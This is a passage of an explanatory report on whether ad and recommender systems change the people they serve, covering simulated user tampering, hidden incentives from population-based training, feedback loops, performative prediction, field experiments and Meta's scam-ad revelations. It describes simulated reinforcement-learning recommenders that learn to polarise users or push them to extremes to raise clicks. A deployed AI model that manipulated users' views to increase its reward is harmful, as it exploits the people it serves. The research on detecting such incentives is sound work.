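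They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each kind of user. With left-wing users, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. For the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists centrist articles. Retraining produced much the same policy each time, and the policy worked in the same way on four kinds of user that the recommender had not encountered in training.

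Showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing article raises the user's chance of clicking articles from their own side by 10%. A strong left user who sees 30 left-wing articles will click 12 of them on average. If the recommender shows seven right-wing articles first, the user will click only 0.7 of those on average, but their chance of clicking left-wing articles will rise from 40% to the limit of 75%. The remaining 23 articles will then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

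The recommender can learn this by accident, even though none of the six counts represents an opinion. Early in training, when it chooses almost at random, some left-wing users happen to get several right-wing articles in a row, and the left-wing articles that follow do unusually well. This raises the estimates for states with those counts, and the Bellman equation passes the increase back to the choices that led to them.

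### An incentive that appeared when the training changed

A system that nobody designed to plan can also come to favour choices that change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, making its users more predictable, or driving the unpredictable ones away. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would act as though it weren't there, however long it trained.

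One test for hidden incentives uses a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a whole point in the next round. A program that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 so that the program would learn from the current reward alone and defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always defected.

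Then they added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but in large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. A program that happened to cooperate was usually in a better position one round later, so it scored well at the next selection and its copies spread.

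Even without selection, three of five runs of plain Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 produced a program that kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last choice, so it cooperated mostly in the good rounds that its own earlier cooperation had created. Setting the discount factor to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore the later effects of its choices.

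Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a small neural network learned to predict which type of article each visitor would click. Putting an article at the top of the page always increased the visitor's interest in similar articles, and visitors who liked the top article became more likely to return. The researchers compared ordinary training with a population of 20 networks selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made visitors' interests change faster and further, and the mix of visitors shifted faster, typically until only one type was left. Among equally accurate networks, selection increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker networks couldn't exploit them. The simulation was designed so that the site influenced its visitors, but changing the training procedure increased that influence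 even though the measure of success stayed the same.

Rotating the programs among several copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely removed the problem in the small tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

Companies also select among ad systems when they test several versions and keep the one with the best results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push even short-term predictors towards long-term manipulation that raises profits. The strength of this push probably depends on how the company runs its tests. Meta's six-week test compared separate groups of people, so a system that turned its own group into keener buyers would have scored higher. Bing randomised each page separately, which would have spread that gain across all the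 versions. In either case, choosing among a few versions a year is much weaker selection than choosing among 20 networks every ten steps.

### Would it work on real people?

Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulated users, so the simulation shows how a learner responds to that effect, but it is not evidence that real people react this way. They call their model greatly simplified, and the same kind of learner can behave differently under other assumptions.

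*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), simulated users whose opinions moved towards content they mildly disagreed with and away from content they strongly disagreed with. Users could leave if they saw too much that didn't interest them. The recommenders chose among seven categories of content, from far left to far right. Three of them used deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and that large platforms are more likely to use. The baseline tried various categories at first and then stuck to the one the user had clicked most often.

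| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 17% | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 61% | 20% |
| Deep Q-learner rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Deep Q-learner rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content | 59% | 18% |
| Deep Q-learner rewarded only for clicks on moderate and centrist content | 51% | 23% |

The learner rewarded for any click avoided extreme content, though users' opinions still gathered around two peaks, one on the left and one on the right. The learner rewarded only for clicks on extreme content first showed users mild content that suited them, then moved on to extreme content once they were engaged, shifting most of them to one end of the scale or the other. Deep Q-learning could therefore find a way to change these users when doing so increased its reward, but maximising clicks of all kinds did not lead it to push them to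 the extremes.

Real users can close the app, which may explain part of the difference. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, every user stays for all 30 recommendations, so a recommender that annoys a left-wing user with right-wing articles loses only a few clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that their learned policy earned about as much reward as a crude baseline, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then used the source with the best click rate so far. They conclude that the learner settled on tampering even though safer policies would have done about as well. But on average a third of the random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing, so the baseline polarises people too. If each opposing article raises the click chance by 10%, those ten steps alone take a strong left user from 40% to about 55%. The similar rewards therefore show that polarising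 users systematically gained little over polarising them by accident, but not how much either gained over leaving users as they were. Testing a policy that never showed opposing articles would have helped to measure that.

Whether tampering increases total clicks also depends on how far ahead the system plans. In the example of the strong left user, showing an opposing article loses 0.3 clicks on average, because the user clicks it 10% of the time instead of 40%. Extra clicks later can outweigh that loss only if enough recommendations are still to come.

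| Rise in click chance from one opposing article | Shortest session in which it pays off |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 recommendations |
| 5% | 17 recommendations |
| 2% | 39 recommendations |
| 1% | 77 recommendations |

With a rise of 2%, tampering would lose clicks in a session of 30. Discounting makes a net gain in clicks harder still. With Meta's daily steps and discount factor of about 0.8, all later days together count four times as much as today, so a day of opposing articles would have to raise the click chance on every later day by about 19% to make up for the same loss of clicks. According to Rawat, the 2019 YouTube recommender looked only 4 to 10 hours ahead.

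Real rewards are also much noisier than simulated ones. Simulated users click between 10% and 75% of the time, but purchases after an ad are rare, so small changes in the purchase rate are hard to detect. A system with hundreds of millions of training examples could find a change in behaviour that many people share, but probably not a plan tailored to one person's weaknesses.

Short horizons and noise are a strong objection to the simulation's pattern of giving up clicks now to get more later. The objection is weaker for ads that bring immediate results and also change the user. A countdown offer may bring in more purchases today than any other ad, in which case the system gives up nothing by encouraging the habit. Carroll and colleagues argue that even one-step optimisation may have led recommenders to promote clickbait and posts that make people angry, since platforms later had to lower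 the ranking of such content. Some platforms adopted long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but these measures also give a learner more room to influence users slowly.

### How much recommendations change people

The best experiments on whether recommendations change people's views concern political content rather than ads, and their results differ. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a YouTube-like video site and recruited 7,851 people for three experiments about gun control and the minimum wage. Participants chose up to five videos from recommendations that were either balanced or mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term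 exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reached the same conclusion with four experiments and nearly 9,000 participants. Single-session experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over months, or one limited to especially susceptible people.

A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Average agreement with Republican policy priorities was 42.5% among those who switched,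 compared with 37.8% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change measurably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was switched off. This helps explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

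The experiment on X is good evidence that recommendations change opinions. It is much weaker evidence that those changes affect later clicks, because the algorithm could have raised engagement even if the change in opinions contributed nothing. It also doesn't show that the system promoted conservative posts *because* they changed people, as user tampering requires. The system may have promoted them simply because they attracted more replies and likes.

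Behaviour on the platform is harder to interpret than answers to a survey. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed users more of one kind of content, and the effect outlasted the campaign. The paper's explanation is that the recommender had updated its policy based on people's responses. If a man sees more running videos for months after such a campaign, the recommender may have detected an interest he already had.

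Research on user tampering doesn't seem to have shown that any deployed advertising system changes people's preferences to increase its later reward. Carroll and colleagues give reasons why such evidence would be scarce even if tampering were common. Outsiders usually need a company's permission to study its system, and a company has little to gain from a study that might find manipulation. Twitter published parts of its ranking code but left out the models' weights, so outsiders couldn't test what the models had learned. The lack of evidence therefore only weakly suggests that ad systems don't tamper with preferences, though it doesn't support the claim that they do.

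### Does it count as manipulation if nobody intended it?

Most people would say that manipulation is intentional. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's 2018 paper *Online Manipulation* defines it as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A system that learned to show countdown offers to people in a hurry might well be exploiting a weakness. But the company may have intended only to raise conversions, and the system has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

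Carroll and colleagues divide manipulation into four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They count a system as having intent if it can be understood as carrying out "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, such as a harmful ad that a system shows once while exploring. They make no claim about the system's mind, and say that its designers remain responsible for it.

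It isn't obvious how to tell whether a system without a causal model intends to manipulate people. One test, from Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The simulated news recommender appears to pass, since it polarises left-wing and right-wing users but leaves alone centrists, whom it can't polarise. A stricter definition by Ashton also requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. The recommender's *Q* values forecast more clicks but not a changed opinion, so by this definition it arguably intends the clicks and not the polarisation. The lack of a causal model therefore affects whether the system intends to manipulate users, but not how polarised they become.

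Baron, another philosopher whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, defines manipulation less strictly. The manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how. That could describe a company that trains a system to maximise purchases and never checks how the system gets them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing to the system its designers' intentions or the product's purpose, or replacing intent with foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. For ad systems, foreseeability seems the more workable standard, because a company can investigate what its ads do to people, but there is no agreed way to measure a neural network's intent.

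It is also hard to judge whether targeted ads are covert, because people usually know only part of how an ad is influencing them. According to Carroll and colleagues, people who know that someone is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded. Customers know that the shoe shop wants to sell shoes, and they can see the countdown clock. They can't see that the system chose this ad because people with similar records bought more over the next two weeks. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective that is hidden from them. Whether the ad fits that definition depends on whether the system's objective is the sale or the later purchases.

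Influence can also be manipulative when it is visible. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on people who know what is happening. They consider covertness a useful sign of manipulation but not a reliable test. A countdown clock may be a similar case, since it can still put pressure on people who recognise the trick.

Harm is difficult to define because people change anyway, and often for the better. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this to an ad system means asking what the person would have seen instead. It might have been random ads, a competitor's ads or none, and each comparison could give a different answer. Some systems are also meant to influence people. One that chooses maths exercises has to change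 what students know, and students may be glad of it.

The guide to running shoes is a similar case in advertising. If a system shows a woman the guide because its readers become interested in running and later buy more shoes, it is exploiting user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, but she may be delighted with her new hobby. User tampering is therefore broader than harmful manipulation, and finding it in a deployed system would not show whether anyone was worse off.

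Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users help decide. A platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after their habits change, whether they approve of the change. They acknowledge that some of the answers would conflict with the platform's own interests.

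## How do the system's choices change the data and the people it learns from?

An advertising system can change its users even if it never plans ahead and gains nothing from the change. It only has to keep learning from people who have already seen the ads it chose. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's choices shape the data or the people it then learns from.

An ad auction has at least three feedback loops, and even a simple click predictor that only makes predictions about the next display can set off all three. In the data loop, the system learns only about the ads it shows, so an early mistake about an ad can go uncorrected because the ad is no longer shown. In the user loop, seeing ads changes people's interests or their willingness to click. In the advertiser loop, companies see how their ads perform and change their bids, budgets and ads.

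### The ad that never gets another chance

Suppose ads A and B both have a true click rate of 1.5%, and their advertisers bid the same amount. The platform shows each ad 100 times. A happens to get two clicks and B gets one, so the platform estimates A's click rate at 2% and B's at 1%. If it always shows the ad with the higher estimate, A's estimate will settle near 1.5% as more people see the ad. B's estimate will stay at 1%, because the platform collects no more data about it.

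Ad A loses its lead only if it goes so long without a click that its estimated click rate drops below 1%, which happens about 40% of the time. The system then shows B again. Eventually one ad takes the lead permanently, and the other's estimate stays at 1% or less.

A little exploration fixes this. If the platform picks between the two ads at random on 10% of displays, B gets 5% of displays even while its estimated click rate is lower. The table shows what the estimates would be if both ads then got clicks at exactly their true rates.

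| Further displays | A | B without exploration | B with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 1.55% | 1.00% | 1.17% |
| 10,000 | 1.50% | 1.00% | 1.42% |
| 100,000 | 1.50% | 1.00% | 1.49% |

If B's true click rate were 1%, the platform would lose about 25 of its roughly 1,500 clicks per 100,000 displays to exploration. Without exploration, it could lose many more. About one in five ads with a true click rate of 3%, twice A's, would get at most one click in their first 100 displays, and the platform might then abandon them.

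Real systems also use similar ads to estimate a new ad's click rate, so the estimate for B wouldn't depend on 100 displays alone. But the same problem can then affect whole categories of ads or groups of people. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares two toy film recommenders. One learned from its own recommendations and wrongly estimated that two users had the same taste, so it recommended the same films to both. The other recommended films at random and didn't make this error.

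Exploration also has to continue, because the best choice changes. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes a system that decides how many ads, from one to six, to show above the search results in a large Android app store. For each search term, it averages the recent results for each number of ads and picks the number with the best average. It does this for 90% of users. The other 10% are split into six groups, each with its own fixed number of ads, so the system keeps getting fresh data on all six options.

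In an earlier 66-day experiment, the best fixed number of ads per search was three. When the new system ran for 22 days, the best fixed number was five. A platform that had stopped exploring after the experiment would have kept showing three. The new system earned about as much as always showing five ads, and users installed about 3% more apps.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* suggests how much a recommender can miss because its own choices shape the data it learns from, although the experiment involved ordinary videos rather than ads. For about a week in 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips slightly higher for a randomly chosen group of users. It stopped the boost for each user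 once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

During the campaign, this group used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, its night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, and so had little evidence that they would watch them until the reminders supplied it. Afterwards, the recommender showed these users proportionally more videos in related categories, such as games and anime, and proportionally fewer about books and cars. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

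This effect is remarkably large for at most one promoted clip per person, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. The users also became more likely to watch whatever the recommender offered, so the celebrities may simply have made the app more appealing. The study did not measure whether anyone was better off. Filling a gap in the data gave people more of what they would watch, but the gap may have helped some of them stop watching and get to sleep.

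### Interests that grow when the system feeds them

The data loop would exist even if people never changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the user loop by representing a person's interest in an item as a number μ, which can be positive or negative. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + *e*^−μ), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 88% when μ is 2. In the simulations, each time the person sees the item, μ goes up by a small step δ if they click and down by δ if they don't.

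On average, μ changes by δ × (2 × click chance − 1) per display. This is zero at μ = 0, +0.76δ at μ = 2 and −0.76δ at μ = −2. A mild interest therefore tends to grow, which makes clicks more likely and so speeds up its growth. A mild dislike tends to deepen in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues call interest *weakly degenerate* if it eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point, and *strongly degenerate* if it also stays away. They prove that weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below it. Under this condition, even an interest that usually returns to the middle is weakly degenerate, because a long enough run of moves in one direction will eventually occur.

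Strong degeneracy, the more worrying result, also requires that the steps be limited in size and that, at the extremes, the average push point outwards and stay above some fixed amount. The condition on the push holds if clicking makes people keener. If people tire of what they click, δ is negative and the average push is back towards the middle. Advertising probably includes both cases. A new runner may want to see more running gear, but someone who has just bought a frying pan has little use for another.

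The simulations compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. All but the random one soon narrowed their selection to the five items whose appeal grew most with clicks, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two bandit algorithms that had to learn them from clicks, because its predictions were more accurate.

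Exploration usually slowed the loop, but it could speed it up by uncovering the items whose appeal grew fastest. Continually adding new items and limiting how often a person sees each one worked more reliably. Individual ad campaigns end, but a category such as sports betting can supply new ads for years.

### A system that is right about the person it has changed

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a contextual bandit that assumes each user's preferences are fixed, although every recommendation changes them. A list of numbers, *w*, describes each item, and another, ψ, describes the user's preferences. The reward for showing an item is the match between the two lists, *w* · ψ, plus some noise. The bandit estimates the preferences as θ, which it refits to all past rewards. It shows item *k* with a probability proportional to exp(*a*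 × *w*ₖ · θ), so as *a* increases, it explores less and more often shows the items with the highest estimated rewards.

Meanwhile, each item the user sees pulls their preferences towards it:

ψ_(t+1) = ψ_t + β_t × (*w* − ψ_t)

The pull β_t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so early experiences have the most influence.

Suppose each item and user is described by one number, with running gear at +1 and cookware at −1. A woman starts at 0.1, a slight preference for running gear, which the bandit has learned correctly. If *a* is 0.5, the bandit shows her running gear 52% of the time. The average of what she sees is 0.05, below her own 0.1, so her preference moves towards 0. If *a* is 2, she sees running gear 60% of the time. The average is now 0.2, so her interest in running gear grows, and the bandit shows her more of it. She ends up at 0.96, with running gear in 98% of her ads. A man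 who started at −0.1 would typically end up at −0.96, seeing almost nothing but cookware.

In general, preferences settle where they equal the average of the items the system shows. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is only one such point if *a* is less than 2/‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of all the item lists taken together. For running gear and cookware, this limit is 1. When *a* is below the limit, everyone's preferences settle at the same point, whatever they liked at first. Above it, there can be several such points, and a person's starting taste helps determine which one they reach. In a simulation with three items, users with different starting tastes reached the same point when *a* was 7 but different points when it was 8.

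In this model, exploration therefore keeps people from the extremes, but it doesn't preserve their original tastes. When many users share one system, those who use it most also tend to pull the others' preferences towards their own.

In the long run, the bandit's estimate θ matches the user's preferences ψ, even though the bandit wrongly treats those preferences as fixed. An engineer who checked the estimate's accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the check would compare θ with the user's preferences after the system had changed them.

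### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, but here each model θ produces its own data, *D*(θ), once a company starts using it. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining wouldn't change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would itself produce.

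One of their examples, adapted to ads, shows the difference. Suppose the true chance that a runner watches a video ad for shoes to the end is

70% + 0.1 × (estimate − 50%),

because the more interest the system expects, the more running videos it shows, which increases the interest. A model that estimates 70% will find that 72% of runners watch to the end. Retraining raises the estimate to 72%, which raises the true figure to 72.2%, and there the two soon meet. That is the stable point.

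The lowest average squared error, however, comes from an estimate of 75%, at which the true figure is 72.5%. This overestimate pushes people's behaviour further from 50–50, making it easier to predict, which reduces the error slightly more than the overestimate adds to it. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this estimate because it treats each batch of data as fixed. A company that tried many models and kept the most accurate could find it, much as selection among networks increased the changes in visitors' interests on the simulated news site.

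Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if small changes to the model have only a small effect on people and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result, no matter how people respond, to any model that learns continuously and whose average shortfall against the best fixed model shrinks to zero.

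Stability doesn't guarantee anyone's welfare, since it requires only that the predictions match what people do. The 2020 theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company uses it, which leaves out habits such as a lasting tendency to ignore ads.

### How people learn to ignore ads

Google has measured how people's experience with search ads changes their inclination to click later ones. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call a decrease "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

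The slow change in people's attitude to ads is hard to measure because it is much smaller than the immediate change in clicks when they are shown more ads. The researchers showed one group altered pages for months, then gave it the same pages as the control group. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned.

To track the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group, chosen at random each day from people who normally saw unaltered pages. That day, the new group saw the same altered pages as the long-term group, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them.

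In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually settled at a new level. They report that whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages those ads led to.

A change that raises revenue at first can lower it in the long run as people respond to it. Suppose adding ads immediately raises revenue by 20%, but people gradually become 20% less likely to click. Revenue then ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its old level, a loss of 4%. A two-week test would record most of the initial gain but miss most of the decline in clicking.

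In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Considering long-term effects helped users here because bad ads made them click less in the future. It would not protect them from an ad that made them click more, such as a countdown offer that got them used to buying in a hurry.

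Long-run results rarely reverse those of a short test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, most of whom considered such reversals rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions named in the paper were changes to content quality, changes to pricing, and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave.

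In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. When researchers estimated these long-term effects from ordinary records instead, their results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

In the more recent app store experiment, people who saw six ads per search brought in 43% more revenue than those who saw one. They also installed up to 5% fewer apps, were up to 2.2% less active each day, and searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they had trouble finding what they wanted. Among people who saw at least four ads, activity kept declining over the 66 days. Even if these losses doubled within a year, as they did at Pandora, they would be small compared with the extra revenue. Unlike Google, this platform might not find that looking further ahead favours fewer ads.

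These experiments confirm that the ads people have seen before affect how they respond to new ones, but they don't confirm the simulations' more dramatic predictions. Google's curves flattened out, which fits the resting points of Lankireddy and colleagues better than the runaway interests of Jiang and colleagues. But Google measured people's attitude to search ads in general, not whether seeing ads about running for a month makes someone keener on running. Both theoretical studies used invented users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that field experiments are short and depend on what platforms allow, while simulations can cover long periods but rest on assumptions that may not hold for real people.

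### When advertisers respond

Advertisers' reactions can help correct the platform's estimates or leave them wrong. Suppose the shops behind ads A and B both bid $2 per click, and the platform now estimates A's click rate at 1.5% and B's at 1%, which is too low. A scores 3 cents and B scores 2 cents, so B never appears. If B's shop raises its bid to $3.10, its ad scores 3.1 cents and wins. The shop at first pays $3 per click instead of the $2 it would pay if the estimate were accurate, but people now see the ad, so the platform collects the data it needs to correct the estimate. If the shop instead concludes that its ad has failed and withdraws it, the platform never collects that data and the estimate stays wrong.

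Advertisers also copy what works. If countdown offers win more auctions than guides to running shoes, shops will make more of them, and people will see more of them even if neither their tastes nor the ranking model has changed. Combined with the data loop, this can keep showing a person the kind of ad they once clicked. That is how someone who clicks on one scam ad on Meta's apps can end up seeing more.

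There is much less evidence about the feedback loop with advertisers than about the one with users. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan found that searches for a brand such as WhatsApp brought in more revenue and more installations when the brand itself was advertising. Their system responded by showing more ads then and fewer when the brand wasn't advertising. Advertisers' decisions therefore changed what users saw, though the experiment didn't vary those decisions at random.

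In an ordinary test, the same advertisers bid for users in both groups. If a change makes them spend their budgets faster in the test group, they have less left for the control group. Yu (2026), in *Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising*, proposes dividing the advertisers' budgets between the groups, so that spending in one can't reduce the money available to the other.

Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that randomise users, like theirs, can't measure how advertisers react. When Google halved the number of ads on its mobile pages, advertisers had fewer slots to compete for and may have bid more for each. If so, the cut cost Google less than it could have predicted from an experiment on a small share of users.

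## Which harms to users have been documented?

The best-documented harms to users can all arise partly from systems that only predict the next click or purchase, and partly from decisions by advertisers and the companies that sell the ads. These harms don't require a system to plan over weeks or change what people want. How much each cause contributed matters, because a better model of users wouldn't change a rule that lets suspected fraudsters keep advertising.

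### Scam ads on Meta's apps

Much of what outsiders know about fraud in targeted advertising comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The reports appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The banned goods include illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, so some of this money came from ads that broke Meta's rules without defrauding anyone.

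Meta separately estimated that it displayed "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day, or more than four times for each daily user of its apps. These ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per thousand displays.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate ads and that Meta had later settled on a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said the documents presented a selective view of the company's work against fraud.

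The ad system contributes most clearly to the harm after someone clicks. According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation treats the click as a sign of interest. Suppose a man clicks an ad for an investment that promises 10% a week, and the model raises its estimate of the chance that he will click such ads from 1% to 3%. The next one, with a bid of $2 per click, scores 6 cents instead of 2 and beats a shoe ad that scores 5. If the man then gives the fraudsters his phone number, the system may record a conversion and target more people like him.

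The documents don't show how many extra scam ads such a person sees. Sean Evans, who sued Meta in November 2026, alleges a version of this pattern in which Meta steered victims of cryptocurrency scams towards ads that falsely offered to recover their money (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). Ad targeting could do this without any special design, since victims have an obvious reason to click on such ads.

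Meta decides which advertisers can enter its ad auction. Reuters found that the company banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. If those systems correctly estimated a 90% chance for each of 1,000 advertisers, all of them could keep advertising, even though about 900 would be fraudsters.

Among advertisers judged 95% certain to be fraudsters, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser. If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or leave it alone, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. A wrongful ban costs Meta and an honest business money, while a missed fraudster mainly harms users.

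In 2024 Meta added a third choice, charging suspected fraudsters more. Suppose the $2 ad in the earlier auction example, which won and paid $1.67 per click, were a scam ad. If a penalty cuts its score by a third, the ad loses. The fraudster can win again by bidding more than $2.50, but then pays about $2.50 per click. The penalty therefore drives away some scam ads and earns Meta more from each click on the rest. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly.

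Other rules made it harder to remove advertisers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

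Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests that enforcement makes a large difference. In 2024 the company calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from banned content, including scams. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and began admitting new Chinese agencies again, and by the middle of 2025 the share was about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to step up their work against scams everywhere. This was not a randomised experiment, and fraudsters' own efforts may have changed over the year. Still, Meta roughly halved the share within six months, which suggests that it has more control over the problem than one would expect from its prediction models alone.

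Meta also considered checking the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue because it would have to block some advertisers, and decided to run the checks only where the law required them. In Taiwan and Singapore, which required them, Meta's tests showed that scam ads fell by as much as 29%.

The ad system then partly undid the gain. If Taiwan blocks an unverified advertiser, Meta's system automatically spends the advertiser's budget where it still can, so the ads appear more often in other countries without anyone deciding to send Taiwan's scams there. According to a March 2025 document, the harm would move along with the revenue.

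It is harder to say how much money users have lost to these ads. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, but that figure covers hijacked accounts, fake dating profiles and free classified listings as well as paid ads. Meta counted 22 billion of these unpaid attempts a day, more than the number of scam ads. The documents also don't compare targeted with untargeted advertising, so we can't tell from them how many victims the targeting added.

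Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and other banned ads, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. User reports miss scams that people don't notice.

After the Reuters reports, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in California in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to file such a suit, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its complaint draws on the Reuters reporting, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds examples, including an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

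Meta is contesting these claims. In one case, it argued that keeping all misleading content away from users is impossible and that its terms of service never promised to do so, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). In another, two financial professionals sued because scammers impersonated them in ads promoting stocks. A federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissing that suit "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

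### Job and housing ads that miss part of their audience

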